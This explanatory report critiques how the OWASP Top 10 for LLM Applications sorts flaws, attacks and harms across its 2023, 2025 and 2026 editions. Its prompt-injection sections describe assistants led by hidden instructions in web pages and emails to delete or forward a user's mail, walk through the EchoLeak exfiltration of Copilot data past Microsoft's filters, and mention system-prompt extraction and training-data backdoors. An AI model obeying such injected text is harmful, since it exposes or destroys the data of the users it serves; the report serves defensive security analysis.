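# Critiques of the category design of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications

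## What the list is and how its ten entries have changed

The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications is a ranked list of ten security risks in software built on large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding assistants. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is an online community that publishes free articles, tools and documentation about software security. The OWASP Foundation, a US non-profit established in 2004, leads the community (OWASP, 2024). The LLM list follows the format of OWASP's long-running Top 10 of web application risks.

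The list has had three editions, labelled 2023, 2025 and 2026. According to Lambros and Wilson (2026), *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, organisations use the list to decide which risks to safeguard against, test for and include in audits. The boundaries between entries can therefore change what a company tests.

### Who writes it, and for whom

The list began in the spring of 2023, when Steve Wilson, then at the firm Contrast Security, was collecting research on LLM security and using ChatGPT to summarise it. He gave ChatGPT a few entries from the web list as examples, asked it to draft an LLM list in a similar format, and sent the result to Jeff Williams, a founder of OWASP. Wilson describes this in an O'Reilly book chapter, *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*. OWASP launched the project that May.

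A much larger group then took over the drafting. According to version 1.1 (OWASP, 2023), it included nearly 500 experts, more than 125 of them active contributors. They brainstormed for a month, wrote up 43 threats, and cut these to ten over several rounds of voting. Sub-teams then refined each entry and released it for public review. By this account, the contributors selected the most important proposals rather than deriving the entries from an agreed principle for dividing up the field.

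The list now belongs to the OWASP GenAI Security Project, which also publishes a separate Top 10 for "agentic" applications, in which a model acts on its own through tools. According to OWASP (2026), Scott Clinton chairs the project, and Wilson, now at the security company Exabeam, sits on its board. Wilson leads the list with Kyriakos "Rock" Lambros, who directs AI standards at the security company Zenity. Volunteers write the list, and sponsors pay for part of the work. Many sponsors, such as Palo Alto Networks and Snyk, sell security products.

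Version 1.1 is written for developers, data scientists and security experts who build LLM applications or plugins (add-ons that let a model use outside services). For the 2026 edition, OWASP (2026) also names software architects, security teams and chief information security officers as readers. A developer wants to know what to fix, while a security chief may want to know what could go wrong and how much to worry about it.

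### What an entry contains

In version 1.1 each entry has a number, a title and a description, followed by common examples of the vulnerability, advice on prevention, a few attack scenarios and links to further reading. Insecure Output Handling, LLM02:2023, shows how the parts fit together:

- The description defines the problem as insufficient checking and cleaning of a model's output before other software receives it.
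- In one of the examples, an application feeds the output straight into a system shell, a program that executes typed commands, and an attacker can then run code on the server.
- The advice is to treat the model like any other user and to validate whatever comes out of it.
- In one scenario, a chat feature turns requests into database queries. A user asks for a query that deletes every table, and the application runs it without a check.

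The same description also distinguishes Insecure Output Handling, which concerns output on its way to other components, from Overreliance (LLM09:2023), which concerns too much dependence on the accuracy of what the model produces. OWASP clarified the differences between related risks in version 1.1, about two months after the original release. *Announcing the LLM Top 10 version 1.1 Update* (2023) lists this among the changes made in response to 35 suggestions from the community.

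An entry laid out this way covers a flaw, some attacks and some harms, whichever of the three its title names. The 2026 edition adds more links to outside catalogues of attacks and flaws, so a security team can look up the matching item there.

### The three editions side by side

OWASP published version 1.1 on 16 October 2023, the 2025 edition in November 2024 and the 2026 edition on 3 August 2026. In the table, the 2023 column lists the entries of version 1.1, which OWASP archives as *Top 10 for LLMs and Gen AI Apps 2023-24*. The 2025 column follows OWASP's *2025 Top 10 Risk & Mitigations for LLMs and Gen AI Apps*, and the 2026 column follows the published order as Lambros and Wilson report it.

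| Entry (latest name) | 2023 (v1.1) | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive Information Disclosure | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive Agency | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Supply Chain | 5, as Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | 3 | 4 |
| Data and Model Poisoning | 3, as Training Data Poisoning | 4 | 5 |
| Unbounded Consumption | 4, as Model Denial of Service | 10 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 9, as Overreliance | 9 | 7 |
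| Hidden Context Exposure | – | 7, new, as System Prompt Leakage | 8 |
| Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | – | 8, new | 9 |
| Improper Output Handling | 2, as Insecure Output Handling | 5 | 10 |
| Insecure Plugin Design | 7 | dropped | – |
| Model Theft | 10 | dropped | – |

Where a row has two names, the later entry took over the earlier one's subject matter. The two names do not always mean the same thing. Overreliance and Misinformation, for example, differ noticeably.

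The 2025 edition dropped Insecure Plugin Design and Model Theft and added two entries that the community had requested. The 2026 edition kept all ten categories but renamed one and moved eight. Unbounded Consumption rose four places, and Improper Output Handling, second in 2023, fell to last. OWASP also changed its ranking method, combining a practitioner vote with counts of public incidents for the first time.

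An entry's number is its rank, so the same number can refer to different entries in different years. LLM06 was Sensitive Information Disclosure in 2023, Excessive Agency in 2025 and Unbounded Consumption in 2026. Only LLM01 has referred to the same entry throughout. A test report that gives a number without a year is therefore ambiguous, so this report gives the year with every entry number.

Sensitive Information Disclosure is the exposure of confidential data through an unauthorised channel. Excessive Agency arises when an application gives a model more functions, permissions or freedom to act than its task requires, so that a bad output can lead to a damaging action. Supply Chain covers compromised third-party components, such as datasets and pre-trained models. Data and Model Poisoning is tampering with the data a model learns from, for instance to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour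 that a particular trigger sets off.

Unbounded Consumption describes an application that does not properly limit use of its model. According to the summary of the 2026 text in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, an attacker can exploit this to take the service down, run up its owner's bill, or copy the model by querying it repeatedly. Model Theft used to cover copying the model. The same summary describes Misinformation as wrong or misleading output that looks credible enough to influence a person's decision, an automated process or an agent's action.

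Hidden Context Exposure concerns text that an application gives to the model but does not show to the user, mainly the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. The 2025 version covered only the system prompt, and OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* advises developers to keep passwords and other secrets out of it because it was never a safe place for them. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* describes the 2026 version as covering any hidden context that an attacker can read back. Vector and Embedding Weaknesses applies mostly to retrieval-augmented generation, in which an application looks up relevant documents and adds them to the model's input. The application finds these documents by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. An attacker may be able to reconstruct private text from the embeddings or retrieve another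 customer's documents.

### Flaws, attacks and harms

OWASP's terms for the ten items vary. In the introduction to version 1.1, contributors write up "threats" and vote to narrow them to ten "vulnerabilities", while the press release for the 2025 edition mostly uses "risks". Much of the criticism concerns distinctions that these terms blur, and an older kind of attack that doesn't involve AI makes those distinctions easier to see.

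Suppose an online shop has a search box, and its program pastes whatever a customer types into a command in SQL, the language programs use to query databases. A customer who types "lamp" gets a page of lamps. If an attacker types a fragment of SQL, the database receives it as part of a single command, runs it, and returns the table of customers.

The *weakness* here is a general type of flaw that many programs may have, building database commands from unchecked input. The *vulnerability* is the exploitable instance of that weakness in this shop's search page. The *attack technique* is what the attacker did, typing a crafted fragment of SQL into the search box. The *consequence* is the resulting harm, the stolen customer table. The *root cause* is the flaw in design or code whose removal would have prevented the failure, in this case pasting the customer's text into the command. A developer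 can remove it with a parameterised query, which sends the command and the customer's text to the database separately, so the text can never run as a command.

Causes and consequences do not match one to one. A thief could have got the same table by guessing an administrator's password, and the same flaw in the search page might have let an attacker delete the table instead of copying it. Knowing only that customer data leaked is therefore not enough to work out what to repair.

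The standard catalogue of weaknesses is the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), in which MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, gives each type of software flaw a number and a description. The flaw in the shop is CWE-89. A newer record, CWE-1427, covers untrusted input to language models. Its guidance, as reproduced in GCVE's *CWE 1427*, is that designers should have the application identify user-controllable input as untrusted and potentially dangerous. Even in this older field, people use terms loosely, saying "SQL injection" for both the attack and the weakness that makes it possible.

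### Prompt injection

Prompt injection resembles the attack on the shop, but it has no comparably clean fix. An LLM receives its input as one stream of text, which the application assembles from the developer's instructions, the user's message and any other material the task needs, such as a web page or an email. Nothing in the stream enforces a boundary between the instructions and the material to be processed. Version 1.1 states that LLMs "do not segregate instructions and external data from each other". A sentence in a web page can therefore work as an instruction.

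In one of OWASP's scenarios, a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page. The page contains a command to disregard the user's earlier instructions and delete the user's emails through a plugin. The model follows it, and the plugin deletes the emails. This is *indirect* prompt injection, because the command arrived in content the model was reading. In *direct* injection, the attacker types the command into the application. Under the 2026 edition, input from a legitimate user also counts as prompt injection if it alters the model's behaviour in a way the developer did not intend, according to Infosecurity Magazine's summary.

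According to Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), a guide from a company that sells testing tools, the 2026 entry also says that LLMs have no clean equivalent of the parameterised query. Version 1.1 had already said that there is no foolproof prevention inside the model. Its advice is for the software around the model, which should give the model as few permissions as possible, ask the user to approve sensitive actions, and mark outside content as untrusted. In the deleted-emails scenario, a model that could reliably tell instructions from data would have prevented the loss, and so would a plugin that asked before deleting anything. By the definition above, the lack of either protection could arguably count as the root cause.

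### The objections and the reply

Critics object to the design of the list on five grounds. Some entries are named for flaws and others for attacks or harms, so the list mixes different kinds of things. Prompt injection can trigger many of the failures that the other entries describe, which makes it doubtful that the list contains ten separate risks. Real vulnerabilities and incidents often fit more than one entry, and two careful people may classify the same case differently. The entries also change between editions, as OWASP splits, merges and renames them. When OWASP replaced Overreliance with Misinformation, it changed the subject from how people use a model to what the model produces. Finally, the ranking rests mainly on votes, without separate evidence of how much damage each risk does.

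Defenders' general reply to critics is that the list is an awareness document, a short list meant to teach and to set priorities. OWASP uses that term on its repository page and offers the list as a starting point for people new to the field. A taxonomy has a stated sorting principle and ideally puts every case in exactly one category, and defenders say OWASP never set out to provide one.

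## Causes, attacks and harms on the same list

The ten titles in the 2026 edition name attacks, flaws, harms and, in some cases, only a part of the system. The table sorts them by OWASP's definitions, which Respan paraphrases entry by entry. The last column gives the best reason for classifying an entry differently.

| Entry | What it names | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| LLM01:2026 Prompt Injection | Attack technique (doubtful) | Some authorities define it as a flaw in how developers build prompts |
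| LLM02:2026 Sensitive Information Disclosure | Consequence | None serious |
| LLM03:2026 Excessive Agency | Design flaw | None serious |
| LLM04:2026 Supply Chain | Component | The text also covers a flaw, trusting components without checking them |
| LLM05:2026 Data and Model Poisoning | Attack technique | None serious |
| LLM06:2026 Unbounded Consumption | Design flaw (doubtful) | "Consumption" could equally mean the resulting bill or outage |
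| LLM07:2026 Misinformation | Consequence | A false answer does no damage until someone relies on it |
| LLM08:2026 Hidden Context Exposure | Consequence (doubtful) | The leak often matters only because a developer relied on secrecy |
| LLM09:2026 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Component (doubtful) | "Weaknesses" suggests flaws, though not which ones |
| LLM10:2026 Improper Output Handling | Design flaw | None serious |

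### Why each entry goes where it does

Improper Output Handling is most clearly a cause, because a developer can remove it by adding the missing checks on the model's output. Excessive Agency is also a cause, although "agency" sounds like a property of the model. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* traces the problem to excessive functionality, permissions or autonomy, all of which are choices by whoever built the application, and its definition applies whatever made the model malfunction. The 2026 text keeps those three root causes.

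Unbounded Consumption is harder to classify because the outages, bills and copied models it covers are all harms. The controls OWASP recommends are limits on input size, request rate and processing time. The harms have a missing limit in common, so the entry fits slightly better among the flaws than elsewhere.

Sensitive Information Disclosure names a harm. OWASP's definition specifies that data reached an unauthorised channel, but not how it got there. In 2026 those channels include log files, the arguments a model passes to its tools, and the timing of its responses. *LLM02:2025 Sensitive Information Disclosure* likewise opens with kinds of data that might leak, such as health records and security credentials, rather than a mistake that could cause the leak.

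Misinformation is also closer to a harm than to a flaw, although a false statement causes harm only if someone acts on it. Lambros and Wilson suggest that practitioners may rank it low partly because many of its incidents involve harm produced by an AI system, not a vulnerability inside an LLM. Hidden Context Exposure is named for its result, the disclosure of text meant to stay hidden. The mistake usually comes earlier, when a developer relies on the system prompt staying secret. OWASP advises against this, and a developer who follows that advice loses little if the prompt is exposed.

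Poisoning is something an attacker does to data or to a model. Prompt injection looks similar, but security authorities define it differently. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, defines it as developers joining their own instructions to untrusted content in one prompt, then treating the response as if a firm boundary had separated the two. That definition makes prompt injection a design flaw. OWASP defines it by what the input does to the model's behaviour, which is why the table lists it as an attack technique. That label fits imperfectly, because OWASP's 2026 definition also covers input from a legitimate user who isn't attacking anything.

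The categories Supply Chain and Vector and Embedding Weaknesses identify where problems can occur, but not what those problems are. Supply Chain covers datasets, base models, downloadable add-ons that adjust a model, and the platforms that host them. The 2026 text adds models that turn out to differ from their publisher's description. Vector and Embedding Weaknesses mixes attacks, such as reconstructing private text from embeddings, with flaws, such as a document search that doesn't check who may read each document.

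Excessive Agency, Poisoning, Sensitive Information Disclosure and Supply Chain name four different kinds of thing, so the objection holds even though other people might classify several of the doubtful entries differently.

### What a developer can do with a finding

The mixture matters most when a tester reports a problem by its entry number. In one example from OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an extension meant to read the current user's documents connects to the document store with a privileged account that can open everybody's files. In another, an extension deletes documents without asking the user to confirm. A developer can fix the first by connecting with the user's own permissions, and the second by adding a confirmation step.

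Suppose instead that a company's assistant tells an employee what a colleague earns, and the tester files this under LLM02:2026. Several different mistakes could lie behind it:

- The model learned the figure from its training data and repeated it. The company may have to remove the record and retrain the model, or stop using it.
- Someone in the personnel department pasted the figure into a prompt, and the application stored it in a log or a shared conversation. The company needs to redact its logs and restrict who can see them.
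- The assistant can search personnel files that the employee may not read. A developer has to make the search check the employee's permissions.
- A hidden instruction in an email told the assistant to fetch the figure. The developer needs to limit what the assistant may do after reading outside content.

Published guidance identifies several causes of sensitive information disclosure. Android Developers' *Prevent sensitive information disclosure* covers leaks from training data, leaks from a user's session, and prompt injection used to extract data. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre adds pasted data that later surfaces through sharing or logs, and models connected to private data sources. Infosecurity Magazine describes accidental input by users as the typical route in the 2026 edition.

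A title that names a harm can also encourage people to look for a single cause. Android Developers gives more than one way a leak can happen, but describes the core issue as the model's inability to tell public data from confidential data. That description fits a model that repeats its training data, but it fits the personnel search poorly, because a permission check would have kept the file from reaching the model.

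The two sorts of entry differ in degree. Excessive Agency has three root causes of its own, and Improper Output Handling requires output to be cleaned differently for a web browser than for a database. Still, a developer can tell from either title which part of the application to check, whereas a report labeled "Disclosure" might belong with the team that trained the model, the team that runs the servers or the team that manages document permissions.

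### Harang's critique of the 2025 edition

In *Thoughts on the 2025 OWASP Top 10 for LLMs release*, Rich Harang (2025) goes through the list entry by entry. Harang works in LLM security and contributed to the previous version but not this one. The essay began as a Bluesky thread after a first read-through, and Harang presents it as one person's opinion.

Much of Harang's commentary is praise. He calls prompt injection in many ways the fundamental vulnerability of LLM applications and finds the entry solid, although he might have separated the direct and indirect forms. He thinks Improper Output Handling gives correct and critically important advice in telling developers to know which software consumes the model's output and to clean the output accordingly. He also likes the remedies under Excessive Agency, and he thinks it is a net good that the list exists.

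Harang's main complaint about Sensitive Information Disclosure is that it "muddles several issues". The category combines leaks of training data, whose feasibility researchers still debate, with leaks of information that users provide. It also includes an attack called Proof Pudding, which as far as he can tell does not involve generative AI.

The remedies then fail to match the threats. OWASP recommended homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data. As Harang explains, this protects a model and its users' queries from an untrustworthy server operator. It does nothing against a person who can send the model prompts and read the answers, which is the threat the entry describes. Harang has similar doubts about federated learning, in which many parties train a model without pooling their data. OWASP also suggested concealing the system prompt, though it warned developers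 in LLM07:2025 not to depend on that.

These mismatches are to be expected when an entry covers everything that can end in a leak, because a remedy for one kind of leak then appears beside the description of another. Harang, however, does not blame them on the entry's title. The 2026 edition made the entry broader still, if Respan's account of its many disclosure channels is right.

Harang finds the same problem in entries that are not named after harms, so renaming the harm entries would not fully solve it. The Supply Chain entry is mostly about tampering, but it includes LeftoverLocals, an attack that recovers other people's session data from the memory of a graphics processor. Harang would move it to Sensitive Information Disclosure. Beyond the obvious limits on use, the remedies under Unbounded Consumption address attacks that unlimited queries make possible, such as copying the model,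 rather than the missing limit. Data and Model Poisoning omits the protection Harang considers most important, control over who can change the training data. In general, Harang wants titles to match the threats and remedies to match the titles, which is a broader request than sorting entries by cause.

He also proposes renaming Excessive Agency "Failure to Implement Least Privilege", after the old security rule that each program gets only the permissions its task requires. The new title would name the developer's omission directly. Other guidance also links excessive agency to unnecessary privileges. MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*, published in April 2026, lists "Excessive Agency" as an alternate term for CWE-250, the flaw of running software with unnecessary privileges. Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities* recommends least privilege as the main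 remedy, along with human approval for high-impact actions.

That second remedy shows where the proposed title is too narrow. An assistant that manages a user's documents may legitimately need permission to delete them. If it deletes them without asking, the flaw is the missing confirmation step, and removing the permission would stop the assistant from doing its job. Harang's title covers excessive functionality and excessive permissions well, but it covers excessive autonomy only if "privilege" includes the freedom to act without asking. OWASP kept the old name in 2026.

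### What OWASP did with its web list

OWASP had already met this problem on its older list of ten web risks, where it renamed Sensitive Data Exposure to Cryptographic Failures in 2021. *A02:2021*, the renamed entry, describes the old name as "more of a broad symptom rather than a root cause". OWASP's Andrew van der Stock told IBM that data exposure has many root causes but people often concentrate on the symptom, so OWASP decided to name its categories after root causes.

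The new title, Cryptographic Failures, is narrower than the old one. A website that shows one customer another customer's invoice has exposed sensitive data without any mistake in its cryptography. OWASP put such flaws under a different entry, Broken Access Control. MITRE's index of the 2021 web list also files CWE-201 there, which covers code that sends someone sensitive information they should not have. OWASP therefore divided data exposures between entries by cause. It still mentions the harm in its description of Cryptographic Failures, which notes that these failures often lead to exposure.

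The web list does not follow the rule strictly. Its 2021 edition includes Injection and Server-Side Request Forgery, and people use both names for attacks. In server-side request forgery, an attacker makes a server fetch an address the attacker chose. MITRE uses the same term for a flaw, the server's failure to ensure that the request goes where it should. Vulnerable and Outdated Components, another 2021 entry, names a component, much as Supply Chain does on the LLM list.

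According to Respan, the 2025 web edition runs from Broken Access Control to Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions, both of which are developers' mistakes. Cryptographic Failures kept its new name. OWASP folded Server-Side Request Forgery into Broken Access Control and renamed the supply chain entry Software Supply Chain Failures, a title that at least refers to a failure, though it doesn't specify what failed. So the web editions make exceptions to the rule for attacks and components, but neither has a title that names only a harm. The LLM list brought that kind of title back in 2023, with nearly the same name OWASP had dropped in 2021.

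The LLM list may mix causes, attacks and harms because the people who drafted its first version worked from threats that experts had proposed. According to IBM's report, the team behind the 2021 web list had data from about 515,000 applications, coded with more than 700 types of flaw from CWE, and sorted those types into groups. Naming categories after flaws is easier when the cases are already labelled by flaw.

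### How CWE keeps flaws and effects apart

MITRE gives flaws and their effects separate fields in each CWE record. *CWE-1426*, Improper Validation of Generative AI Output, describes a product that uses a generative AI component but does not sufficiently check its output. The "Common Consequences" field covers the execution of unauthorised code or commands, whose impact depends on what the model's tools can reach.

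MITRE's record for prompts, CWE-1427, works the same way. The flaw is that a developer builds prompts from outside data in a way that leaves the model unable to tell a user's input from the developer's directives. The consequences depend on what the developer has connected to the model, and include offensive replies, attackers reading confidential data and attackers running code. MITRE lists "prompt injection" only as an alternate term and calls it "attack-oriented" because people use it for modified prompts regardless of the underlying weakness.

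One of MITRE's examples is a joke-telling agent with a secret token in its system prompt. When a user asks the agent to repeat what it has been told about its secret, it prints the token. On the OWASP list this could be Prompt Injection for the method, Hidden Context Exposure for the leaked text, or Sensitive Information Disclosure for the harm. MITRE treats it as one flaw with a consequence, and says the developer can either add an instruction not to reveal the token or redesign the agent so that it needs no secret in its instructions. Redesigning is much safer, because a model may repeat anything in its input.

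The example also shows how hard the separation can be. In a comment on the same record, MITRE warns that a different CWE may apply when the core concern is sensitive information inserted by accident, which seems to describe the token in the system prompt. MITRE adds that indirect prompt injection may also have a different root cause.

MITRE warns more strongly about CWE-1426. It discourages people from using the entry to label real vulnerabilities, partly because they often misinterpret it, and describes prompt injection as "an attack that works against many different weaknesses". It advises analysts to check first whether the cause is an older flaw, such as code injection. In the summer of 2026, the vulnerability database GCVE listed 19 vulnerabilities that cite CWE-1427 (*Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*) and three that cite CWE-1426 (*Improper Validation of Generative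 AI Output*).

The numbers are small partly because many reported AI vulnerabilities result from ordinary flaws. Of the 17 weaknesses in MITRE's collection for AI products, 13 are general software flaws such as missing authorisation. MITRE admits in its notes to the collection that common attacks on AI are still difficult to distinguish from the underlying weaknesses. It explains under CWE-1426 that researchers tend to study attacks on a new technology and their effects before anyone analyses root causes. OWASP's mixture reflects that state of knowledge, and a clean list of causes would have been hard for anybody to write in 2023.

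### Mapping the entries to CWE

In *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) tried to connect the two systems. They searched CWE's hierarchy by keyword for flaws matching the 2025 entries, then compared the candidates' descriptions and consequences. The table shows their result, with the CWE names shortened.

| Entry | Matching CWE records |
|---|---|
| LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection | 79 cross-site scripting; 89 SQL injection; 94 code injection; 77 command injection; 1427 |
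| LLM02:2025 Sensitive Information Disclosure | 200 exposure of sensitive information |
| LLM03:2025 Supply Chain | 829 using functions from an untrusted source; 494 downloading code without an integrity check |
| LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning | 345 insufficient checking of data authenticity; 347 faulty checking of digital signatures |
| LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling | 116 improper encoding of output; 502 unpacking untrusted data |
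| LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency | 862 missing authorisation; 306 missing authentication |
| LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage | 200 exposure of sensitive information |
| LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | 203 observable differences in behaviour; 208 observable differences in timing |
| LLM09:2025 Misinformation | None |
| LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption | 400 uncontrolled resource use; 834 excessive repetition |

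The mapping adds the most information where OWASP's title names an attack or a component. A developer who reads "poisoning" learns from the CWE records to check where the data came from and whether anyone has altered it. The mapping adds almost nothing for the two entries about leaks, because both lead to CWE-200, whose name describes the exposure rather than the mistake that caused it, so a developer who looks it up still doesn't know what to repair.

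Misinformation has no matching record. Singh and colleagues explain that it stems from the generative behaviour of LLMs rather than a classical software flaw. The nearest record is probably MITRE's *CWE-1434*, which covers models that produce too many errors because of badly configured settings. This covers only part of the problem, since a well-configured model can also be wrong.

A mapping like this depends on judgement. Singh and colleagues match Excessive Agency to missing authorisation and missing authentication, where the application makes no check. MITRE matches it to unnecessary privileges, where a check may take place but the account has too much power. OWASP's example of the privileged account fits MITRE's choice better.

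### The case for naming harms

One could reply that a list of causes alone would omit the harms many readers are looking for. A security chief deciding whether to approve a chatbot wants to know if it could leak customer files or give staff false information. Few would recognise either worry in a title about permission checks or output encoding. In *Securing AI Systems*, Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025) see OWASP's strength in its practicality and clarity, and note that it does not aim to categorise attackers' techniques in detail.

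The gap in the CWE mapping supports the reply. If OWASP accepted only entries based on a recognised software flaw, it would have to drop Misinformation or split it into flaws that nobody has catalogued yet. Organisations would still have to deal with convincing false answers.

A list can cover harms without using them as categories. In a guide for Japan's AI Safety Institute, Kiribuchi and colleagues sort attacks on AI systems into eleven types by technical method, then link each type to its effects, such as leaked information or exhausted resources. They chose this design after finding repetition in a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sorts attacks partly by the attacker's objective. Model poisoning has three identifiers in that taxonomy, and two other items describe identical attacks with different aims.

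The CWE links in OWASP's 2026 edition partly address this, since a tester who finds a leak can follow them from the harm to possible flaws. Unless the tester records the flaw as well as the entry number, the next person has to repeat the search.

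## Is prompt injection the cause behind the other entries?

There are two ways to test the objection that prompt injection causes most of the other entries. One is to follow a documented attack from start to finish and see which entries it involves. The other is to imagine that prompt injection no longer worked and ask how much of each entry would be left.

### EchoLeak, step by step

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found a way to steal confidential data through Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their email and documents. Microsoft fixed the problem in May, before the researchers published the attack in June, and said it had no evidence that anyone had used it. Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstructed the attack from public sources in *EchoLeak* but did not carry it out themselves.

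The attacker only has to send an employee an email. It reads like an ordinary business message, so Microsoft's filter for injected instructions lets it through. When the employee later asks Copilot about a project, Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents and follows the attacker's instructions. Its answer includes a link to an image, and the link's address contains confidential details from those documents. The employee's program tries to load the image without a click, and that request sends the details outside the company.

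Two other defences should have stopped this. Microsoft removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but its filter missed one way of writing them. Microsoft also allowed images only from approved domains, but one approved Microsoft service would fetch outside addresses on request, so the attacker could route the image through it.

Reddy and Gujral assign each step to an entry, using the 2023 numbers. The last column adds the 2026 successors.

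| Step | Entry in 2023 | Successor in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The hostile email gets past the filter | LLM01:2023 Prompt Injection | LLM01:2026 Prompt Injection |
| Copilot retrieves it alongside internal files | LLM08:2023 Excessive Agency | LLM03:2026 Excessive Agency |
| The answer contains an outside link | LLM02:2023 Insecure Output Handling | LLM10:2026 Improper Output Handling |
| The link becomes an image that loads by itself | LLM06:2023 Sensitive Information Disclosure | LLM02:2026 Sensitive Information Disclosure |
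| An approved service passes the request on | LLM02:2023 and LLM06:2023 | LLM10:2026 and LLM02:2026 |
| Copilot follows an instruction not to mention the email | LLM09:2023 Overreliance, perhaps also LLM02:2023 | LLM07:2026 Misinformation, perhaps also LLM10:2026 |

One attack touches five of the ten entries, and Prompt Injection covers only the first step. Some of the other labels are debatable. Copilot read only what the employee was entitled to read, and it is meant to read email, so calling its agency "excessive" is doubtful. Reddy and Gujral object that Copilot mixed an outsider's email with internal files. In the fourth row, "disclosure" describes the harm, while the mistake is that a program loads an image from whatever address the model wrote. The 2026 edition seems to put that mistake under Improper Output Handling. Advait Patel, who created OWASP's DockSec tool, told ReversingLabs,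 a software security company, that the scope now includes programs that fetch links automatically.

EchoLeak had more than one root cause. A model that ignored instructions in emails would have prevented the theft, and so would a program that asked the employee before loading outside images. Reddy and Gujral compare eight defences against each part of the attack. They expect that strict rules on outside domains, or a person approving the use of external content, would stop the automatic leak, but that tagging untrusted text in the prompt would not. The comparison is theoretical, and it seems inconsistent with their statement elsewhere that a hard separation of trusted and untrusted text could have blocked EchoLeak. The difference may be that a model can overlook a tag.

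OWASP uses a very similar attack as an example of Excessive Agency (LLM06:2025). An assistant that should only summarise a user's email has a plugin that can also send messages, and a malicious email gets the model to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. OWASP offers three ways to avoid this, none of which makes the model better at resisting prompt injection: a plugin that can only read mail, a login that permits only reading, or a rule that the user must press "send".

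### If someone solved prompt injection

Suppose someone invented a defence that stopped prompt injection the way parameterised queries stop SQL injection. Text in an email or a web page could no longer work as an instruction, and no user could talk a model out of its developer's instructions. Models and developers would still make as many other mistakes as they do now. The table applies this assumption to the other nine entries and is based mainly on Respan's account of the 2026 text.

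| Entry | What would mostly stop | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| LLM02:2026 Sensitive Information Disclosure | Theft through hidden instructions, as in EchoLeak | Training data that the model repeats, private data in logs, searches that ignore permissions |
| LLM03:2026 Excessive Agency | Attackers steering an agent through what it reads | Damaging actions after a model's own mistake |
| LLM04:2026 Supply Chain | Very little | Compromised packages, models that differ from their description |
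| LLM05:2026 Data and Model Poisoning | Instructions planted in documents that the model retrieves | Backdoors, false or biased training data |
| LLM06:2026 Unbounded Consumption | Hidden instructions that set off expensive work | Floods of requests, agents stuck in loops, copying of the model |
| LLM07:2026 Misinformation | False answers that an attacker dictates | False answers that nobody intended |
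| LLM08:2026 Hidden Context Exposure | Most attempts to talk a model into revealing its instructions | Secrets that the developer never told the model to withhold |
| LLM09:2026 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Hostile instructions in retrieved text | Private text reconstructed from embeddings, searches that reach another customer's data |
| LLM10:2026 Improper Output Handling | Harmful output that an attacker causes through a document | Unchecked output from ordinary requests, insecure code written by an assistant |

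Hidden Context Exposure would shrink the most. In MITRE's example of the joke-telling agent with a secret token, an instruction not to reveal the token would become a reliable fix, although a developer could still forget to write it. Exposure can also aid prompt injection. Lambros and Wilson report that many real incidents involve both problems because attackers expose the hidden context to write a better injection.

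Without prompt injection, Sensitive Information Disclosure, Excessive Agency and Improper Output Handling would each lose an important trigger, but the underlying flaws would remain. OWASP lists two common kinds of trigger for Excessive Agency, prompt injection and a model that makes things up because a harmless prompt was badly written or the model performs poorly. An agent with unnecessary permission to delete customer records might misread a request and delete the wrong ones. The developer would have to remove that permission whether the cause was a misreading or an injected prompt.

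Most poisoning would remain possible even if prompt injection were solved, because it works through what a model has learned. A backdoor's trigger can work without the model mistaking it for an instruction. Supply Chain attacks may not involve the model at all, as when a software package is compromised. They can also precede prompt injection, since OWASP names a malicious or compromised extension as one possible source of injected text.

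Vector and Embedding Weaknesses would also keep most of its content. According to Respan, many attacks in this category succeed even when the retrieved text contains no instructions, because they exploit how similarity search works. An attacker who can reconstruct a private document from its embeddings doesn't need to inject a prompt.

Misinformation and Unbounded Consumption can occur without an attacker. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told ReversingLabs that one request to an agent can turn into dozens or hundreds of operations, as it calls the model again, queries other services and retries failed steps. An agent stuck in a loop can exhaust a budget just as an attacker can. Cohen recommends budgets for each user and session, and limits on the number of steps. These controls would still be necessary if prompt injection were impossible.

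Mend.io (2026), in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, goes further and says the incident record shows that the most expensive failures had no attacker. The record doesn't support this, because Lambros and Wilson counted incidents rather than losses, and many of the incidents under Misinformation are deepfakes or disinformation that somebody made on purpose. Still, a model can be wrong without an attacker, and solving prompt injection would not prevent those errors.

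Prompt injection therefore underlies most entries only in a weak sense. It can contribute to a failure under nearly every entry, but Hidden Context Exposure is probably the only one that would lose most of its content if prompt injection were solved. At least five of the nine (Supply Chain, Poisoning, Unbounded Consumption, Misinformation, and Vector and Embedding Weaknesses) would keep most of theirs. This test counts kinds of failure without measuring how often each occurs or how much damage it does. If most serious attacks on agents begin with injected text, solving prompt injection could prevent far more harm than the table suggests.

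### A vulnerability, or a way of reaching one?

Security researchers also disagree about what prompt injection is. Joseph Thacker, who reports flaws to companies for rewards known as bug bounties, argued in *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability* (November 2025) that it is usually a delivery mechanism and almost never the root cause. His impression, which is not based on a count, is that in about 95% of cases the real vulnerability is what the application lets the model do after an injection.

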